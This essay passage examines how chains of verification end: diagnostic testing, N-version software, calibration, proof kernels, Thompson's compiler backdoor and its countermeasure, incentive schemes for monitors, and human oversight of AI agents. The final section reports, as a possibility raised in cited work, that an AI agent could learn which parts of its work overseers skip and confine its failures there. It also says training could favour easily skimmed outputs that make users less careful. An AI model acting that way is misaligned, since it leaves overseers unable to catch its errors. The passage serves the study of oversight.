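Durieux states a more basic objection in *Knowing in the Teeth of the Diallelus*, a 2021 draft. If we already know the conditional probabilities, the endless chain is a finite problem that we can solve with a formula, and it rests on those probabilities as its foundation. If they need support too, we have to find it. In his example, a bacterium's chance of having some trait depends on mutation rates. The rates rest on research, which rests on knowledge of how to run experiments, which rests on probability theory, and so on. Until that series ends, we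 have no figures to put in the formula.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg "simply assume" that α and β are given, and Durieux quotes their remark that they are not trying to answer the sceptic. Durieux's objection seems right, and it applies equally to the doctor's 90% and the supervisor's, since measuring such rates directly requires ground truth.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that researchers can sometimes estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing who has the condition. The method requires running both tests on everyone in two groups, with the condition more common in one group than in the other.

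When a single group takes both tests, each person is positive on both, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. The shares of people with these four results add up to 100%, so any three determine the fourth, and the data supply only three separate numbers. But the base rate and the sensitivity and specificity of each test make five unknowns. Many different combinations of these would produce the same three numbers.

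A second group supplies three more numbers. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, the second group adds only one unknown, its own base rate.

| | Numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two groups, same error rates in both | 6 | 6 |
| Two tests, two groups, different error rates | 6 | 10 |
| Three tests, one group | 7 | 7 |

Each observed number gives an equation. If p is the base rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test, the share of people who are positive on both tests is

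p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂).

Multiplying the two sensitivities assumes conditional independence, meaning that among people with the same true state, the two tests err independently. If the first test misses an impaired operator, the second must be no more likely to miss him than it is to miss any other impaired operator. Without this assumption, we need at least two more unknowns, one for how strongly the tests' errors are correlated in people who have the condition and one for people who don't. That makes at least eight unknowns, too many for six equations to determine.

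Hui and Walter tried the method on two tuberculosis skin tests, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One group of people came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a sanatorium in Missouri.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Infected in the school district | 2.7% |
| Infected in the sanatorium | 71.7% |
| Infected people missed by Mantoux | 3.4% |
| Infected people missed by Tine | 3.1% |
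| False alarms with Mantoux | 0.7% |
| False alarms with Tine | 1.6% |

Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. Mantoux had missed 3.0% of them and Tine 3.3%, close to the estimated rates. This is encouraging but a little surprising, because both tests rely on someone looking for a hardened swelling on the arm. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The comparison covered only missed cases, not false alarms.

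The equations have a second solution, a mirror image of the first, that fits the data equally well. In it, 97.3% of people in the school district have tuberculosis, and both tests are wrong about nearly everybody. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the established test is of some use. That is hardly controversial for tuberculosis, but people must know it before they start. With a pair of tests for consciousness, the calculation could sort patients into two classes, but somebody would still have to say which class was conscious.

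The two classes may also differ from those the researcher has in mind, because Hui and Walter's method finds whatever condition explains the agreement between the tests. If two anaesthesia monitors were an extreme version of those Schuller's team tested, they might respond only to muscle activity and correctly detect its presence or absence 95% of the time. If their errors were independent, the method would estimate a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% for both. Those figures would be correct for muscle activity, but a researcher who applied them to wakefulness would be misled, because each monitor would miss 95% of the patients who were awake and paralysed.

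The requirement of equal error rates is also a problem. Bodien and colleagues used two kinds of recording on two groups of brain-injured patients, those who followed commands at the bedside and those who did not. To apply Hui and Walter's method, we would have to assume that each kind of recording missed the same share of aware patients in both groups.

### What happens when the errors are not independent

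Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated how wrongly assuming that tests err independently can distort estimates of their accuracy. In each simulated study, 500 people took five imperfect tests. Four of the tests were similar and tended to miss the same infected people, as blood tests might all miss mild cases, while the fifth worked differently. The researchers then estimated the accuracy of all five as if their errors were independent.

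The estimates were least accurate for the fifth test, although it was the independent one. When the other four all missed a mild case and the fifth detected it, the analysis tended to count the detection as a false alarm. Its range for the fifth test's specificity should have contained the true value in 95% of the simulated studies, but did so in only 8.3%. Treating the fifth test as perfect was worse, because the range then never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth.

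They also reanalysed results from 320 feverish patients in Thailand who had taken five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The estimated sensitivity of one test, a laboratory culture, ranged from 60% to 74% depending on which tests' errors the analysis allowed to be correlated. Five tests have 32 possible patterns of results, more than are needed to estimate the error rates, so the researchers could also compare how well each assumption fit the data. The assumption that all the errors were independent seemed to fit worst. Two tests in two groups provide only six numbers to estimate six unknowns, so they don't allow such a comparison.

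*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that researchers ideally use what they know about how the tests work to decide beforehand which ones are likely to err together. This is sensible advice, but it means that researchers need to know why the tests go wrong instead of who is ill. Laboratory scientists may well know this about a blood test, but it is harder to find out for two psychiatrists who trained at the same hospital.

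### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Independence matters even more when a manager uses a second interpreter to read the same trace. If two unexamined doctors each pass the operator and their errors are independent, their passes are together worth 6.14 × 6.14, or about 38. Having a supervisor examine the first doctor raised the value of her pass to only 8.34, so a second reader seems a far better use of money than a check on the first. The advantage shrinks if the doctors might share a fault. With a 5% chance of a fault that makes both give the same worthless verdict, their passes are together worth only about 17.

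Engineers had the same idea about software. Several teams separately write a program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails once in 10,000 runs and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together only once in 100 million runs. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

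Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that takes radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 finished versions had to pass 200 randomly generated tests and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which they had good reason to trust.

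Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If failures at those rates were independent, two or more programs would fail on the same test about 127 times in a million. It happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, considered only one of the two angles at which this happens. The students had not copied from one another, and the same faults appeared in programs from different universities.

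Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. This alone can make shared errors much more common. Suppose two doctors each misread 1% of easy traces and 50% of hard ones, and one trace in ten is hard. Each doctor misreads 5.9% of traces overall. If their errors were independent across all the traces, they would both misread about 0.35% of them. Because the same traces are hard for both, they would both misread about 2.5%, seven times as many, even if they had trained separately and never met.

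The experiment has limits, which Knight and Leveson acknowledge. It used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the technique criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complained that some had described it inaccurately. The result also doesn't make several versions useless, since a majority vote can still remove many errors that the versions don't share. (When Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI, joint failures were almost four times as frequent as independence predicted, but voting in threes still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds.)

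The gold version, which served as the ground truth in this experiment, was itself a program somebody had written. If all 28 versions had shared a fault, nobody would have noticed it. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely, and pointed out that such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion. But it would mislead an engineer who wants to show that his versions fail independently, because an undetected shared fault makes them look better than they are.

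He can't easily show by testing that the programs fail independently, either. To confirm that two programs fail together only once in 100 million runs, he would need several hundred million runs and would have to know the correct answer for each. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when lives depend on the software, experiments cannot justify assuming independence, and that the arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

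Small changes in working conditions probably wouldn't make the errors independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults more closely and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce joint failures. Knight and Leveson had already pointed to the practice of hardware designers, who look for ways all the copies of a component could fail at once and change the design to prevent them. A manager who fears that tired doctors will misread the same faint traces could do the same by making the second check a reaction test, which doesn't involve reading a trace.

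## How practices bring the checking to an end

Hospitals, laboratories and armies rarely work out how much each level of checking adds. They stop at some level and get on with the work. In *Grading the Graders*, a proposal for classifying the methods people use to check language models, Yin (2026) suggests asking what ends a particular chain of checks, because it is no use asking in the abstract who verifies the verifier. Yin's candidates for the endpoint are a small program that checks proofs mechanically, a definition, and an agreed standard. Institutions that depend on people have found other stopping points, some of which are better suited to checking cognitive states.

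### Standards that are right by definition

A police force that doubts a breath analyser can ask a technician to test it on a gas of known alcohol content. The supplier knows the content because it compared the gas with a reference sample. The institute that made the sample weighed out the alcohol on a balance, and it checked the balance with weights that someone had compared with better weights. Until 2019 such comparisons ended at a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris, whose mass defined the kilogram. When metrologists compared the cylinder with its official copies after about a century, they found differences of around 50 millionths of a gram. Because the cylinder's mass was one kilogram by definition, these differences counted as changes in the copies.

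The kilogram is now defined using a fixed value for the Planck constant. Nobody can discover that the value is wrong, since it is part of what "kilogram" means. But someone still has to build equipment that applies the definition, and each later comparison in the calibration chain adds some error. If five comparisons each have a typical error of 0.5%, and the errors are independent, the typical error at the end is 0.5% × √5, or about 1.1%. A calibration certificate describes the analyser only on the day of the test, so it can't rule out later damage, such as from an officer dropping it the next day.

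Metrologists were free to choose the kilogram because nobody had an opinion about exactly how heavy it should be, but "conscious" already means something, so a definition of it can be wrong. Suppose anaesthetists defined unconsciousness as a reading below 60 on the bispectral index monitor. Its readings could never be wrong, but some of Schuller's volunteers would have counted as unconscious while they were signalling with their hands. Anyone who finds this absurd is judging the definition by another standard.

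A convention can end a dispute about a person's cognitive state if everyone agrees to settle a different question instead. If a legislature sets a limit for drivers of, say, 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, a court can ask whether the driver was over the limit and doesn't have to ask whether the driver was impaired. This makes the law easier to apply, but it may miss a dangerous driver at 79 milligrams or penalise a safe one at 81.

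### A part small enough to inspect

Mathematicians who want more certainty than a human referee can offer use proof assistants, programs that check a formal proof step by step. A proof assistant may be very large, and its many procedures for finding proofs probably contain bugs. In the usual design, these procedures can only propose steps, which a short program called the kernel accepts or rejects. If the kernel is correct, a bug elsewhere can waste a mathematician's time but can't make the assistant accept a false theorem. Some kernels are only a few hundred lines long, so other people can read them in full.

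The kernel belongs to the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for a verification to be reliable. *Trusting the Verifier*, a lecture slide from TPTP, a project that collects test problems for theorem-proving programs, states that "A weak trusted system is more trusted". A program that can take only small steps has fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. According to the slide, programs that check one another's derivations are either all correct or all wrong, and only empirical verification ends the cycle of doubt. The experience of many people who have tried to break a kernel is evidence of that kind, although it isn't proof.

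The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Yin makes this point about systems in which a language model writes both the statement and the proof. In one of Yin's experiments, a model had to find every value of *a* that satisfied a condition. It answered 2, and a program confirmed that 2 worked by substituting it into the problem. But 0 also worked, and the program couldn't detect that it was missing. Similarly, a manager could obtain a valid proof that a screening program passes only fit operators, even though the proof defines "fit" as reacting within half a second.

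### Thompson's compiler

The trusted base is usually larger than it looks, because the kernel runs on other software. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the best-known demonstration. A compiler turns the source code that people write into the executable code that a machine runs. Programmers often write a compiler in its own language and use an old copy to translate the new one. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to exploit this:

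1. Change the compiler's source so that whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a password that the attacker knows. Anyone who reads the source will see this.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source, it puts both changes into the new copy.
3. Translate the altered source once, install the result, and remove both changes from the source.

Every later copy of the compiler will contain both changes, although its source is clean. Thompson gave a harmless example of the same mechanism. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character to the language, a programmer had to write its code number, 11, in the source once. After that, the source could define the symbol in terms of itself, and each new copy of the compiler would get the number from the one before. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people from code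 they can't trust.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation, answered him by bringing in a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, the suspect is a compiler that has translated its own source:

1. Translate the suspect's source with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source specifies, though its machine code will look different, because different compilers produce different code.
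2. Use that result to translate the suspect's source again.
3. Compare the new result with the suspect, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and the new copy came from the same source through programs that behave identically, so they should match exactly. If it contains Thompson's changes, the new copy will lack them and the two will differ. The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately corrupted.

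Wheeler explains in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the second compiler may be slow, or even malicious, as long as nothing malicious in it affects this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. It is also easier to believe that the compilers are independent than it was for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, because unrelated teams may well make the same mistake but are unlikely to plant the same malicious code.

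Passing the comparison shows only that the compiler matches its source. In 2016 programmers discovered that a Microsoft compiler was adding code that reported on the use of their programs, and Wheeler notes that his method would not typically detect this. In a mailing-list discussion that shared the dissertation's title, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust can continue indefinitely until people accept something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that one can define "compiler" more broadly to include other components and test them in the same way. This covers more of the system, but something still remains untested. Wheeler also says that comparing two chips is fundamentally harder than comparing two files.

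Nobody can check a psychiatrist the way they might check a program, by reading its source code and rebuilding it. An institution can still rely less on her judgment, for example by having her record the patient's exact answers so that a colleague can judge them separately.

### Planted answers

An airport screener watches X-ray images of suitcases for hours and almost never sees a bomb. Her employer can test whether she is paying attention by having software insert a picture of a bomb into the image of an ordinary suitcase. Her supervisor can score the result without being able to read X-rays, because the software records what it inserted. This is called a known-answer test. Someone creates a case, so its correct verdict is known, and slips it in to see whether a checker catches it.

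The method has spread widely. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) mentions US government investigators who smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near their own officers. Companies that pay people online to judge the quality of images mix in some images whose quality the companies already know.

It takes many such tests to establish a low error rate. A screener who misses one threat in ten still has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of catching 20 in a row. If she catches all of *n* planted threats, her employer can be 95% confident that her miss rate is below about 3/*n*, so she would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that she misses fewer than 1%. This estimate applies only to threats like the planted ones, and a screener who has seen the whole library of false bombs may simply recognise them.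 The physicists who tested Weber's bars with electrical pushes also faced the question of whether the pushes resembled the signals they were looking for.

Planting false threats also changes the performance it is meant to measure. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Frequent false threats may therefore make screeners better at finding real ones, but may also lead the employer to overestimate what the same screeners would catch if the tests stopped.

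Laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many of them and compares their answers. A common score is

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / acceptable spread.

A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. If a blood sample contains 0.80 grams of alcohol per litre and the acceptable spread is 0.04, a result of 0.90 scores 2.5 and should be rechecked. Laboratories usually know which samples are tests and can give them to their best analyst, so some organisers disguise the samples. Organisers who don't know the true value often use the average of the participants' results. If most of the laboratories make the same mistake, the organisers treat a wrong value as correct, and the few laboratories that avoided the mistake get bad scores.

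To test people who judge minds in this way, somebody has to supply a mind in a known state. In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that he and other healthy volunteers had told psychiatric hospitals they were hearing voices, and that every hospital had admitted them. Staff at another hospital doubted that they could be fooled, so he announced that he would send them impostors over the next three months. For 41 of the 193 patients, at least one staff member was confident that the patient was an impostor, but Rosenhan said he had sent none. The journalist Susannah Cahalan later found reasons to doubt much of his account of the original visits. If the second study happened as he described, it shows that merely announcing a known-answer test can produce false alarms.

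### Who guards the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom husbands hired to watch their wives. About five centuries earlier, in Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk and not know where on earth he is, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) observed that if every guardian needs another, enforcement seems impossible because it would require an infinite number of guardians.

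Hurwicz thought that societies avoid this regress in several ways. Some people, whom he called intervenors, won't take bribes and have enough power or standing to restrain those who would. Even without intervenors, if corrupt officials have corrupt but elected supervisors, voters can remove the supervisors, although those voters are among the people the officials police. He also imagined three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2.

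As evidence, such a circle is no better than two breath analysers that a technician has adjusted to match each other. But Hurwicz was concerned with conduct, which a circle can influence without any outside guard. A guard who expects a colleague to report him has a reason not to steal, and the colleague has the same reason to report him. However, the circle works only if, as Hurwicz put it, watching succeeds in producing truthful behaviour. If all three guards agree to share the treasure, each has a reason to keep quiet. Hurwicz also notes that even a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the rules when everybody else is breaking them.

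Some evidence suggests that both incentives and intervenors matter. The Innovation Growth Lab summarises a 2002 field experiment by Nagin and colleagues, in which an employer varied how closely it monitored its staff. A significant share of employees behaved like rational cheats, but a substantial share did not respond to the rate of monitoring. The difference was related to how well employees thought the employer treated them. An organisation that hopes to rely on its honest employees still has to identify them.

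### Rahman's till

Elections and colleagues give a guard little reason to do tedious work that nobody else sees. Rahman begins with that problem in a 2012 paper in the *American Economic Review*. In the paper's example, Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to count the till each night, so she hires Bob to count it and report any mismatch with the bills.

1. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays a bonus for finding none, he can report that instead.
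2. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to count either.
3. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On all other nights she pays him only if he reports none.
4. Bob can't tell what sort of night it is without counting. Once he has counted, the truth is the answer that gets him paid.

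Suppose that counting is worth a dollar's trouble to Bob, and that Ann takes money on one night in ten. Following the proportions in Rahman's formulas, she might pay $2.22 for a correct report of no mismatch and $20 for a correct report of a mismatch. If Bob counts, he makes on average

0.9 × $2.22 + 0.1 × $20 − $1 = $3.

If he always gives the same report without counting, he makes $2, whichever report he chooses. The less often Ann intervenes, the larger the reward for detecting it has to be. The reward is $200 if she intervenes one night in a hundred, and $2,000 if she intervenes one night in a thousand. Rahman acknowledges that his scheme can require arbitrarily large payments, which real employers may be unable to make.

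It can also treat Bob unfairly. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob will report the mismatch and lose his wage. He can't tell a theft from one of Ann's tests, but as long as thefts are rarer, a mismatch is more likely to be a test, so he will still report it.

In Rahman's general version, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday. The employer usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to shirk, and pays Robinson when his report matches the instruction. Friday can't work all the time, because Robinson would then have nothing to discover and would stop looking, and Friday would stop working. The employer loses some output to these arranged lapses, but Rahman points out that a harmless signal would work instead, such as asking Friday to change the colour of his socks.

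That leaves the regress, since Robinson may cut corners too. Rahman's answer has three steps:

1. Some shortcuts change how often Robinson's reports match the arranged lapses. The employer can detect these and make them unprofitable.
2. Other shortcuts leave the pattern of reports exactly as it would have been, whatever Friday does. Such a shortcut reveals Friday's lapses as well as the prescribed method would, so nobody needs to prevent it.
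3. Robinson may then find an even easier shortcut of the same kind, but the same reasoning applies to that one. If he has a finite number of options, he eventually reaches one that he has no reason to abandon.

In the restaurant, Bob might weigh the coins instead of counting them. If his reports are just as accurate, Ann loses nothing by not knowing which he did. Ending the checking here is much better than relying on blind faith, because the only conduct left unchecked doesn't affect the result.

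The argument requires that some kind of monitoring can detect each of Friday's lapses. In an example Rahman gives, none can, because Friday plays solitaire and to Robinson this looks exactly like work. If Friday never does worse by playing than by working, no contract can make him work. An operator who stares at a control panel while thinking about his holiday presents the same problem to anyone who checks him by looking.

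Friday could also tell Robinson what his instructions were, and then neither would need to make any effort. With only the two of them, Rahman finds no way to stop Robinson from buying this information. With a second worker, Rahman can do more. Robinson and the workers then pay one another, and the payments always add up to zero. The employer gains nothing by lying about the instructions, so nobody needs to monitor her. In other cases the employer may be tempted to take money from the till, deny it and keep Bob's wage, so somebody has to hold a record of what she did.

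A monitor may also keep quiet out of fear. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a game in which an employer depends on reports that nobody can verify. If the employer acts on every report, the person reported can easily tell that the monitor spoke, and retaliate.

Incentives influence what people choose to do. They can give Plato's guardian a reason to stay sober before his watch, but they can't prevent a stroke or improve his judgement. If Bob became unable to count, Ann's secret withdrawals would eventually reveal it, but no payment would restore the ability.

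### Testing the work instead of the worker

A manager who gives his operators a reaction-time test before each shift doesn't need to know why the slow ones are slow. Ana, the ferry officer with a stopwatch, couldn't tell a tired helmsman from a drunk one, but that does no harm if the captain only wants to keep slow helmsmen away from the wheel, because both will be slow. The test would also catch a helmsman who had taken a sedative, whom Ben's breath test would miss.

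In return, the captain has to assume that quick reactions go with good judgement at the wheel, and that the result will still hold at the end of the shift. People can often rouse themselves for ten minutes when they know someone is timing them.

Some people also manipulate tests that compare them with their own earlier scores, by responding slowly on the first test so that later scores look normal. Athletes have done this on baseline concussion tests so that an injury wouldn't keep them out of a match. An operator who would rather go home can instead respond slowly on tonight's test.

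Testing during the work avoids some of these problems. Many trains have a device that requires the driver to press a pedal or button at intervals, and applies the brakes if he doesn't. It doesn't have to detect whether he is asleep, dead or distracted. But drivers can learn to press the pedal almost automatically while drowsy. To test more complicated abilities, airlines have pilots handle an engine failure in a simulator. This is closer to the job than a button test, although a pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

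### Making one person's state matter less

An organisation can also accept that it will sometimes be wrong about people and limit what any of them can do alone. Hurwicz mentions physical arrangements that need no guards, such as car parks where devices slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and a traditional punishment of leaving the offender on an island without a boat. Banks limit the sum that one clerk can approve. Missile crews need two officers to turn their keys together, though the president in Hering's case needed no one else's agreement to order a launch.

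Suppose that each officer has a 1% chance of acting when he shouldn't and a 1% chance of failing to act when he should, and that their errors are independent.

| Who must agree | Wrong action | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1% | 1% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two officers to agree makes wrong actions a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles the failures to act. This is sensible where waiting is safe, as it usually is with a large bank transfer. An urgent reactor shutdown may call for the opposite rule, under which any one person can act. Requiring two out of three officers to agree reduces both kinds of error but means paying another salary.

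These figures depend heavily on the two checks being independent, and a common cause can undermine two officers just as it can two tests. A junior officer may turn his key because his senior has turned hers, or may sign a form because he assumes she has read it. The record then shows two decisions although only one officer has made one.

Such a rule can also create new risks, as the history of airline cockpits shows. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. He had hidden his illness from the airline, so the checks on his state of mind had failed. European regulators quickly recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. A member of the cabin crew then had to go in whenever a pilot came out, so the armoured door was open more often and for longer, and the airline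 had to trust more people inside. The following year the regulators allowed airlines to decide for themselves after assessing the risks, and several later dropped the rule.

### Writing down what nobody has checked

All these methods leave some assumptions unchecked, and people forget them. In *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, Suzuki and Abe (2026) propose recording them. They write about digital credentials, such as an electronic degree certificate that an employer can check by computer. A valid signature shows that whoever controls a certain key signed the certificate, and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the university meant what it signed or that the employer should accept the degree.

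They write the employer's decision as D(E, A, R, P), where E is the evidence available to the computer, A the assumptions it accepts, R the rules of inference and P the employer's policy about what to accept. They use "trust" to mean adding something to A, usually because the evidence can't settle it. They recommend recording each assumption with its subject, scope and date, and the party responsible for it, so that if it turns out to be false, people can find the decisions that depended on it.

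The manager of the power station could keep such a record. He might note that the night-shift doctor reads sleep traces correctly, that this judgment covers healthy adults but not people with epilepsy, that it dates from 3 March, and that the medical director is responsible for it. If somebody finds a serious mistake in the training manual in June, the manager can identify the doctors who learned from it and the verdicts to recheck. Without the record, he would have to doubt all the verdicts or none of them.

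Suzuki and Abe also distinguish two ways of delegating a check. If an outside laboratory returns evidence that the employer can recheck, that evidence goes into E. If it returns only a statement that everything is in order, the employer has to add an assumption to A, that the laboratory did its job. They argue that an employer can delegate the work of checking but not the choice of assumptions, because an employer who lets someone else decide what to trust is no longer verifying. This is partly a matter of definition, and many employers would be glad to have someone else verify for them. But the rule is useful in practice because it makes a named person responsible for each assumption, which gives that person a reason to reconsider it.

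A record can contain only the assumptions somebody has noticed. Nobody at the power station would have written down that the air was free of carbon monoxide. Writing an assumption down also doesn't make it more likely to be true.

| Method | What it still assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Each comparison with the standard was sound, and the standard measures what matters | The instrument drifts, or the definition replaces the real question |
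| Small trusted base | The kernel and everything beneath it work, and the theorem is the right one | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Comparing independent compilers | The second compiler does not contain the same trick | The source code itself is harmful |
| Known-answer tests | Planted cases resemble real ones, and nobody recognises them | Special effort on the tests |
| Guards who watch one another | Each expects the others to report him | All of them collude |
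| Rewards for finding arranged lapses | The monitor can detect real lapses and doesn't know about the arranged ones | The worker tells the monitor |
| Performance tests | The test resembles the work, and the result lasts | Quick reactions with poor judgement |
| Two-person rules | The two people decide separately | One defers to the other, or neither acts in time |
| Recorded assumptions | Somebody noticed the assumption and keeps the record up to date | The false assumption was never on the list |

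## Monitoring the people who oversee AI systems

If a company that uses AI assumes that a competent person has looked at what the system did, it is worth writing that assumption down. Many companies now give work to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. An agent may ask its user for permission before it deletes a file or makes a payment. The user then also oversees the agent, and has to judge it and stop it if necessary. Her approval means little if she is too tired or inattentive to refuse. Users who receive many such requests often stop reading them properly, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses as "approval fatigue".

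Airport screeners can also lose concentration, but AI systems, unlike suitcases, can adapt to the people checking them, because developers often train them on people's reactions. If a tired user's quick approval counts as a success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this could happen without any developer intending it. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts of its work. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

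### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and halt the system, for example with a stop button. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

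These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for many high-risk systems. The leasing federation Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the second date was postponed from 2 August 2027.

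Article 14 mostly covers what the system must make possible. A provider could satisfy it with clear displays and a working stop button even if the overseer were half asleep. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, an overseer can detect a problem only if the relevant information is available, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. Only the last two depend on her state of mind, so even a perfectly alert overseer will fail if the log omits the relevant information. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor arrangements create an illusion of control, in which the overseer is blamed for harm she had no means of preventing.

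### Busy reviewers who missed the fault

People can do a lot of checking without examining the part that needs their judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said they had noticed their carelessness only after something went wrong. The researchers then asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

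They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Hardly any participants simply accepted the agent's code. Most did some extra checking, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

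| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code. In five tasks, they misread the evidence in front of them. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how well the reviewer thinks she checked), behavioural oversight (what she visibly did) and effective oversight (whether she fixed the defect).

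These measures often disagreed. Participants were nearly as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but mainly when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. To use these ratings, a supervisor would need to know each reviewer's usual rating, and reviewers would have to keep answering honestly once their ratings had consequences.

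More time for research may not help a reviewer who has already seen the system's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then saw the answer of a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model's answer.

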